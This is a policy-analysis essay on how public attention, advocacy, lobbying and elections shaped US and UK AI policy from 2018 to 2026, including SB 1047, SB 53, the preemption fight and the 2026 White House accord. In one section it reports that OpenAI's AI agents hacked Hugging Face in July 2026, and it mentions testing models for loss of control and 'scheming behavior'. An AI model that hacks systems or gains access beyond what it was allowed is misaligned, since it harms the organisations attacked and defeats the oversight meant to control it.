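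Party mattered more once a bill came to a vote. The researchers collected more than 1,700 individual votes on the final passage of AI bills and separated consumer protection bills, such as those against discriminatory software, from the rest, most of which promote economic development. They estimate that a Democrat had a 99.8 percent chance of voting for a consumer protection bill and a Republican an 84 percent chance. Even the Republican figure is high because bills that reach a final vote usually pass. Conservative legislators were also less likely to support these bills, while members of the committee that handled the bill were more likely to. Votes on the other bills showed no clear pattern by party or ideology. But the gap between the parties was growing, and by 2022 the average AI vote divided them more than the average vote on other subjects.

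None of these models measures how much the public or the press was talking about AI, so they can't rule out that public attention mattered. They do show that AI laws became more likely each year, even after allowing for the economy and party control. Growing public attention could help explain that trend, as could growing use of AI or the time it takes to draft a bill.

In the email experiment, Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in well-resourced legislatures, which have full-time staff, and in states with little or no experience with AI laws. But Parinandi and colleagues found no significant link between a legislature's resources and its AI bills or laws, and states that had already considered AI bills were more likely to introduce new ones. The offices most likely to open an advocate's email were therefore not the ones most likely to produce a bill. Advocates who choose targets by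 who clicks may mainly reach well-staffed legislators who don't plan to legislate on AI.

### Whom legislators say they listen to

After the email experiment, the same researchers invited the legislators to take a survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the results alongside a set of case studies. Only 129 offices replied, about 2 percent, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Among the respondents, 65 percent already believed it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait.

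The survey asked respondents to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and also gave more weight to the public. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. Survey answers are weak evidence of whether politicians actually listen to the public, but these suggest that the two parties may be receptive to different messengers.

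Two Colorado laws fit this pattern. In 2021, the state legislature debated a bill on how insurers use AI to set prices. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, while insurance associations, agents and chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, academics were the largest group of witnesses on a bill to restrict facial recognition, which won more Republican support even though its rules were stricter. The witnesses may not explain the gap in Republican support, because the bills differed in other ways. For example, the insurance debate centred on racial discrimination, an issue on which the parties already had fixed positions.

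In Idaho, advocates changed their argument to fit their audience. A 2019 bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial would originally have required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators disputed that bias was a problem. The sponsor and the head of the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business to such software, then stressed transparency instead of bias. The legislature removed the bias requirement and unanimously passed a law that opened the software to public inspection.

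### Evidence from before ChatGPT

These studies all describe how lawmakers responded to AI when few of their voters had ever knowingly used it. Jacobson and colleagues published in 2026, but they ran their survey in the winter of 2021–22 and their cases end in 2022. The posts Schiff studied end in 2019, and his emails went out in 2021. The bills Parinandi and colleagues studied end in August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Pluribus News reports in *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* that the release galvanised state policymakers.

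The finding about ethics is probably the most outdated. It comes from a period when people talking about AI online were mostly interested in its commercial promise, whereas most voters in the 2026 midterms expected AI to do more harm than good. Politicians therefore take a bigger electoral risk by ignoring ethical worries now than they did in 2018, when only a small minority on Twitter raised them. Party loyalties have probably become more important too, since Jacobson and colleagues see fewer openings for bipartisan action after 2022.

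Emails like these may have less effect now simply because messages about AI are no longer a novelty in most legislative offices, as they were in 2021. The emails did best in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, and there are fewer such states today. A think tank's story about a wrongful arrest also now competes with many other messages about AI.

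## Which government decisions on AI can be traced to public attention?

The best evidence for the years since ChatGPT's release comes from the histories of particular decisions. Campaigners and companies tend to tell these histories in ways that suit them. Political scientists check such accounts with process tracing, which looks within a single case for facts that favour one explanation over another.

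Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts these facts by how much they can prove. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out. If an open letter caused a summit, someone in government must have known about the letter before the government decided to hold the summit, so an invitation dated a week before anyone there knew about it would rule the letter out. Passing this test proves little, because many other things also happened before the summit. Smoking-gun evidence, such as a memo in which an aide proposes the summit because of the letter, would nearly prove the link, but the absence of such a memo wouldn't disprove it, since governments keep most memos secret.

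Politicians' public statements usually aren't smoking-gun evidence of why they acted. A governor who vetoes a bill is unlikely to say he did it to please donors, and a prime minister who wants a summit will choose quotes that make it sound urgent. Rival explanations can also both be right, as a 2019 addendum to Collier's article points out. Publicity might put a subject on the agenda while lobbyists or academics write the law.

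### The 2023 letters, the UK summit and Biden's order

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

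The companies didn't pause. By September, Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the March letter, told Axios he saw the British summit as the best remaining chance of slowing AI down (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

The best evidence that the campaigners influenced the British government comes from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks. He told voters that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and he didn't claim that they had demanded action. The statement therefore seems to have influenced him because of who had signed it, without any pressure from the public.

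The dates don't fit this account well. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting in May 2023 at which Sunak asked the three company heads why they had signed the statement and invited them to the summit. The meeting was on 24 May, six days before the statement was published. Sunak may have seen it early, since it must have circulated among the signatories. Or TIME's two sources, whose account appeared 20 months later, may have confused two conversations. If they did, and the invitation does date from that meeting, the published statement fails the hoop test as a cause of the decision to hold a summit, because it came after the decision. It could still have affected what the summit discussed. But existential threats were already a topic at the May meeting, according to a joint statement quoted in Inquirer Technology's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure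 society benefits* (2023). The March letter was early enough to have caused both the decision to hold a summit and the discussion of existential threats.

Other events may also have contributed. Britain had set up a task force on advanced AI in April, and according to Verdict's timeline of UK policy, the G7 leaders called for "guardrails" a few days before the Downing Street meeting. After the summit, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for it. In the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford attributed the timing to investment. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. He said this investment had made both the public and policymakers interested in AI. If so, the letters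 and the summit may partly have had the same cause.

The letters probably helped make extinction a respectable subject for a prime minister, and so affected the government's agenda. They had much less effect on the law. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and he created an AI Safety Institute to test companies' models with their consent. TIME reports that officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and dropped the request when the companies objected. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three advanced ones that the public couldn't yet use. It often didn't publish its results or say whether the companies had acted on them.

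British policy then moved away from the campaigners' concerns. In 2025, Britain declined to sign a statement at the Paris AI summit and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to Opinio Juris's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, from Queen Mary University of London, reports that the government also delayed its planned AI bill indefinitely.

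The link to Biden's order is weaker, because much of the order continued work that began before either letter. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), a fact sheet from 4 May, lists a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" from the previous autumn, a set of voluntary standards for managing AI risk, and a February order against biased algorithms. Around the same date, the Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank close to the Democrats, was calling for an executive order. When Biden signed one, Cantwell (2023), in *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, said it built on recommendations from the government's own advisory committee. Maria Cantwell was well placed to know because she chaired the Senate's commerce committee, but she may also have been sharing credit, as politicians often do.

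In the spring, Fox News, for *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, asked for the administration's reaction to the proposed pause and got no answer in more than 24 hours. This silence proves little, because the White House was already paying attention. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, who was in charge of AI strategy, says he had begun to think that Americans weren't worried enough. He invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and Harris's colleagues to the White House to talk about AI. If the profile is right, Reed was ahead of public opinion, and the advocates who reached him used the inside strategy. (A film reportedly worried Biden too.)

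Public anxiety after ChatGPT probably made the order more urgent, and the letters added to that anxiety, but nobody has produced evidence that the order would have looked different without the letters. The order required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Donald Trump had promised to repeal it, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

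### California's veto and its narrower law

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to a disaster, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

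The bill is clearly connected to the extinction statement, because the Center for AI Safety published the statement and its lobbying arm was one of the bill's official sponsors. But the sponsors worked directly with legislators, and the statement may have contributed only by making the group better known. Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, and has said he became interested in the subject through conversations with people who worked on AI in his district.

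The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, when it had received little national attention. Over the summer it became controversial. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, along with Elon Musk and more than a hundred people from the entertainment industry. Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic, but nine members voted against it when it returned to the senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

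Polls that supporters of SB 1047 commissioned found large majorities for the bill, while a poll for the state's chamber of commerce described the bill differently and found much less support. Campaigners often assume that publicity helps the side with more public support, but it may not have done so here, because it also alerted the bill's opponents, some of whom could reach the governor directly. The rise from one opposing senator to nine fits this explanation, though the industry would presumably have lobbied against such a costly bill without any newspaper coverage.

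In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, and that smaller models might be just as harmful. Earlier that month he had said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. The companies had made both arguments. Their lobbying may have persuaded him, or he may have studied the bill and agreed with them. He wasn't opposed to all AI regulation, since in the month before the veto he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes.

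Newsom also appointed a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on the most capable models. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener expanded his smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their report, and said so. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

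SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

The evidence that the expert report shaped the law's text is nearly conclusive, because the provisions match and Wiener, the sponsor, said where they came from. Publicity contributed earlier, when the fight over SB 1047 made it awkward for Newsom to veto that bill and do nothing else. His experts' work then gave Wiener a draft that Newsom could accept. Without the fight, Newsom might not have convened the experts, but this is a guess about his motives. The narrower law also suited companies better, and Anthropic endorsed it.

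SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it can now be enforced. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to know whether the framework has ever caused the company to delay a release. Other states have followed California. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that a proposed federal law would replace.

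### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption is a federal rule that prevents US states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

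Opposition then grew quickly. Attorneys general from 40 states and territories had already written to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Child-safety groups, musicians' organisations and some of Trump's populist allies, such as Steve Bannon, also campaigned against it. On 29 June Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and on artists' likenesses. She abandoned the compromise a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

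Blackburn's reversal is the best evidence of outside pressure in any of these four cases. She had accepted the compromise, but her allies attacked it, and within about a day she rejected it. She said the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, and that Congress should pass federal protections before overriding the states. A draft bill she released in March 2026 supports this explanation. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it would preempt conflicting state laws, but it also includes a bill to protect children online and another to protect people's voices and likenesses.

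Senators were less strongly opposed to the moratorium than the lopsided vote suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting for it and losing, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many opponents also had reasons unrelated to public attention. Governors and attorneys general defend their powers with or without press coverage, and Tennessee, where music is a major industry, already had a law against AI imitations of singers.

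General public opinion probably had little influence, since most people hadn't heard of the moratorium. The pressure came from organised groups that were watching the bill. Publicity among those groups put the moratorium on senators' agenda and almost certainly affected the bill's text, since a clause that had passed the House was dropped. Their arguments were mostly about children, artists and states' rights, with little about extinction. The campaigners also had an easier task because they were trying to block a change, and Gilens and Page's data suggest that the American political system favours those who do.

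The near-unanimous Senate vote left existing state laws in place. Five months later, in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties objected. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, argued that an executive order can't block states.

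The coalition may still have influenced the order. David Sacks, Trump's main adviser on AI, said that the administration wouldn't target state laws that protect children online. The threat to those laws was one of the main objections to the moratorium. The administration had complained about a patchwork of state rules, so it probably made this exception because it feared another fight, though we don't have a document that proves it.

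Congressional proposals have also moved towards the states' position. The moratorium would have blocked state safety rules for ten years without adding federal ones. A draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 would preempt state laws on how companies develop AI, but only for three years, and would add federal duties on testing and auditing. By November Trahan was working on a version that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. This last shift surely came partly because the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress.

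### The 2026 incidents and the White House accord

In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, as WLRN recounts in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

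Trump first responded on 14 September by calling the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and mocking industry leaders for requesting regulation that would bankrupt them. The day before, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. But on 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

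The accord probably would not have appeared that month without the alarm. The companies' leaders had just publicly called for restraint, an election was five weeks away, and in an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The incidents also seem to have influenced the text. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the companies promised controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which fairly describes what had gone wrong in July.

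The accord's voluntary approach predates the Hugging Face attack. In June, Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think he was reacting to cybersecurity risks. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the September signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. So the alarm may explain why Trump acted in September, but it doesn't seem to have changed what he was willing to do. The company heads had called for a slower pace, but they signed a page of promises about monitoring and audits.

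The companies may also have had motives unrelated to public attention. A company that expects regulation may prefer a promise it helped to write, whatever the public thinks. A shared set of auditing commitments might also reassure each company that its competitors were bearing the same costs.

The incidents had a clearer effect on Congress's agenda. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill on rogue AI agents on 9 September and cited the Hugging Face hack as an example of the problem. This is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the hack influenced the bill. It doesn't show that campaigners or news coverage did, because members of Congress could have learned about a hack of this size from briefings.

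The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, fails the same test. It would require the developers of the most powerful models to report incidents and submit to outside review, and WLRN reports that the government could suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, days after the attack, but it grew out of their draft of 4 June. The attack may have helped the bill get noticed, but it can't have caused them to start writing it. In Kingdon's account of policy windows, successful advocates need to be ready when an opportunity comes, as Obernolte and Trahan were.

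Being ready didn't produce a law that year. A House committee approved several parts of the June draft in July, but none had reached the floor when Saxena reported on them in mid-September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, and that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Members of both parties then launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

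The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that by early December lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the main contents of a federal law or on preemption. It also reported that a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the security of chip exports to China had added urgency. If Congress passes a law in 2027, historians will have to separate the effects of the summer's incidents from those of the election and the scandal. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits, told the news agency she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and states were passing their own laws. Her view is useful because she works with legislators, though advocates have an interest in sounding hopeful.

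The accord had barely begun to operate. On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines, which The Jerusalem Post lists in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date. The meeting shows that the White House was still working on the accord. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and nobody outside the companies can yet say whether the controls work.

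### Did alarm produce harsh bills or only promises?

Critics and supporters of AI safety campaigns both make sweeping claims about how public attention has affected AI policy. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the press flooded the public with doomsday scenarios in 2023, and that governments around the world proposed stringent AI bills shortly afterwards. The article doesn't name any of the bills, so the claim is hard to test.

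The EU's AI Act, the best-known strict law, fails the hoop test because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, although legislators later added rules for general-purpose models. Some American proposals fit the claim better. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework that would have required companies to get a licence for advanced models, and SB 1047 followed five months later.

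But the strict proposals kept coming after the tone of the coverage had changed. According to the Freethink essay, coverage had moved from treating AI as a threat to treating it as an opportunity. Yet in 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would stop companies from releasing their most powerful models until the government had tested them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that the tests would look for loss of control and "scheming behavior". Biden's order and SB 1047 had used the same computing threshold. The threshold and the phrase come from the vocabulary of AI researchers and policy specialists rather than from newspaper readers, and these specialists evidently had access to the people writing the bills.

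Alarming coverage may still have made legislators more willing to listen to those specialists, but it hasn't been enough to get the harshest proposals enacted. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and in September 2026 Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that he hadn't yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor. That month Senator Bernie Sanders, joined by Representative Greg Casar, announced a proposal to ban superintelligence permanently. It has attracted attention, but there is no sign yet that it can pass.

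Disappointed campaigners claim the opposite, that publicity has produced only voluntary promises. They can point to the testing agreements at Bletchley, the 2026 accord, and the safety commitments that Biden's White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep those commitments under Trump, and only some explicitly said yes. It also doubted that the pledge was the only reason companies had done what they promised.

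This claim is also too strong. Governments made promises first, but binding measures followed. SB 53 is binding, the Senate's vote preserved binding state laws, and Biden's order imposed duties until Trump revoked it. The British institute was voluntary for companies, but it was a working government body with £100 million in public money. The executive branch can get companies to sign a document in weeks, while a law on catastrophic risk needs a draft, a majority and usually some agreement with the industry. Thirty months passed between the pause letter and SB 53. By that precedent, December 2026 was far too early to conclude that the summer's alarm had produced only the accord.

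Binding action came sooner on another worry about AI, the cost of electricity. A federal permitting bill that senators introduced in September 2026 included protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, and Trump signed it on 3 December. Voters' anger about power bills probably helped. But the bill was mainly about permits, which many industries wanted to get faster, so the customer protections may have passed because they were part of a bill that businesses also supported.

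## Can advertising, elections and local protest turn public concern into decisions?

In late October 2026, 85 percent of likely voters in Iowa and 87 percent in Ohio told a pollster they wanted the government to test AI systems for safety before companies release them. Congress has never required such tests. Campaigners who use the outside strategy have tried to turn public concern into decisions through advertisements, money for election campaigns, and protests in towns where companies want to build data centres, the warehouses full of computers that AI runs on. The protests have produced by far the most decisions, but those decisions restrict the buildings rather than the AI systems inside them.

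### How much do voters want AI rules?

The Iowa and Ohio poll came from Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt. Inquire asked about 500 likely voters in each state about ten proposals, and every proposal won at least 73 percent support. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that Inquire didn't state in its memo who paid for the poll.

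Other sponsors had an interest in the answers. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members could lose work to AI, paid for a survey that Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict regulation, worked with the polling group Data for Progress to survey more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from AI companies' political committees, according to Common Dreams (2026). But polls without such a sponsor find similar majorities. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac University's September poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter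 guardrails.

The wording of the questions still makes these majorities look firmer than they are. Inquire also asked its respondents to choose between "reasonable" safety measures, even if America isn't always first in the AI race, and putting innovation first with fewer rules. In each state, 67 percent chose safety, about 20 points fewer than had supported testing when the question included no tradeoff. Republicans in Iowa chose safety by 50 percent to 39. Even this wording made safety easy to choose, since few people oppose "reasonable" measures and the question included nothing that respondents themselves would have to give up.

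A bigger problem is that few voters rank AI as their most important issue. In the NBC exit poll mentioned earlier, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*, in El País (Uruguay), reports that when the New York Times and Siena University asked likely voters in September which issue mattered most to their vote, only 11 out of more than 1,500 named AI or data centres. NBC asked about AI by name, and voters could call it a major factor even if another issue, such as petrol prices, decided their vote.

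A third kind of question gives a result in between. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it 11th of 16 issues. The economy ranked first, at 84 percent. Respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, so this figure is also weak evidence of what they would give up for AI rules.

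Some of the difference between September and November may be real, because alarming news about AI continued all autumn. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), based on the network's exit poll, found that data centres weren't the most important issue on Election Day either. The Times poll also found that 18 percent of voters had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 3 percent for immigration. Politicians who disappoint the public on AI therefore risk losing fewer votes than the large majorities suggest.

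### Eight million dollars of advertising

Advertising could in principle make AI a more prominent public concern. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, launched an $8 million American campaign called Protect What's Human. In *Protect what's human*, Combs describes two of the campaign's 60-second ads. One asks whether children will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and says that machines can't raise them. The other praises the working people who built America and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

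As Combs describes them, neither ad mentions extinction, although the institute had gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence only months earlier. One prominent supporter of the campaign was Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son, who had talked at length with a chatbot, took his own life.

Combs does not report a measured effect of the campaign. Polls from before and after it couldn't isolate its effect, because the Hugging Face attack and the fight over data centres happened in the same year. The institute could have measured the effect by showing the ads in randomly chosen cities and comparing what people said or did there and elsewhere.

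Several facts suggest a small effect. Eight million dollars is about three cents for each American adult, and the industry's main political network spent as much opposing one candidate in a Manhattan primary. In the German experiment described earlier, news hardly changed people's policy preferences. Most Americans already agreed that the government should regulate AI, so the ads would have been most useful if they had made people care more or act. But the only request in the ads Combs describes is to "regulate AI", so viewers don't learn which bill to support or whom to call.

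### AI money on both sides of the midterms

Election spending has a specific target, and AI companies and investors paid for much of it. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the industry's main network. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. On the safety side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First.

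Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to punish candidates they associated with the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance, which is funded partly by technology workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

People at OpenAI were divided. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) analyzed campaign filings and found that OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000 directly to campaigns, and that many of the largest donors seemed to work in areas related to AI safety. Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000. These sums are small compared with the super PACs', but candidates can spend direct donations as they like, including on staff. Brockman later abandoned a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, partly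 because OpenAI employees revolted.

Some donors to the safety side wanted mainly to protect candidates from the industry's money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi he started giving because he feared a rich and ruthless group would scare politicians into silence. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks high-profile industry spending did lead candidates to avoid talking about AI. He warns that safety donors could also provoke a backlash if they gave too much money to a few conspicuous groups.

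The side that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures, which are based on reports to the Federal Election Commission up to 6 November. The two main networks gave higher figures for their own spending, perhaps because the federal reports cover only money spent for or against particular candidates. Elon Musk spent several times more than both sides together, mostly to help Republicans.

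The ads often had little to do with the donors' dispute over how to regulate the most advanced AI systems. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes a Leading the Future ad that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI. Public First planned ads praising Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting limits on chip exports to China, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

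Many Democratic candidates campaigned on data centres instead. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article relaying Politico's reporting, says that no Democratic campaign ad mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election cycle. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti compared AI companies to the businesses that had "left us with their mess to clean up", as Garekar (2026) reports in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*. Campaigns don't usually pay for ads on subjects they think voters will ignore, so these ads are good evidence of what politicians believed about public opinion, but they don't show that advertising created the anger.

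### Did AI decide any races?

Both networks claimed success in November. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. These records are weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Gage found that Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

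Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates from both parties who favoured AI rules. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district, it supported the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats nationally, and party affiliation explains these results much better than candidates' positions on AI.

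Tomorrow Together attacked six candidates and Guardrails Alliance attacked five, with both targeting the Ohio senator Jon Husted. All of the targets lost. Most were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. That wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, but many other things can decide a single race.

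An earlier Democratic primary was a clearer test of the donors' influence. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored his state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. The early attacks may have made him better known. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was nowhere near the front of a crowded field until the industry singled him out. He lost despite his reputation for AI safety and nearly twice as much AI money spent for him as against him.

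The best case that AI decided a race comes from South Carolina and Ohio, where Democrats won Senate seats after making data centres a major theme. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that industry-linked groups spent $4.8 million to help Graham. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's ads called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was a serious liability for him.

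Even in Ohio, voters didn't clearly prefer Democrats on AI. Two weeks before the election, Inquire found that 43 percent trusted Republicans more on the issue and 39 percent trusted Democrats more. Brown still won by about five points. His attack on data centres may have worked without making his party more trusted on AI, or he may have won on other issues. He was also a former senator whom Ohio voters knew well. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, told McHugh, Sutton and colleagues that the Iran war and its effects at home were among voters' top concerns, though he thought Republicans' closeness to the technology industry had also hurt them.

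Two attempts to isolate the effect of data centres on voting produced opposite results. In one, an academic survey of 1,000 adults in August, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, suggests that the backlash hurt Republicans. But some people may have turned against data centres because Trump was promoting them, in which case their dislike of Trump would explain both their opposition and their voting plans.

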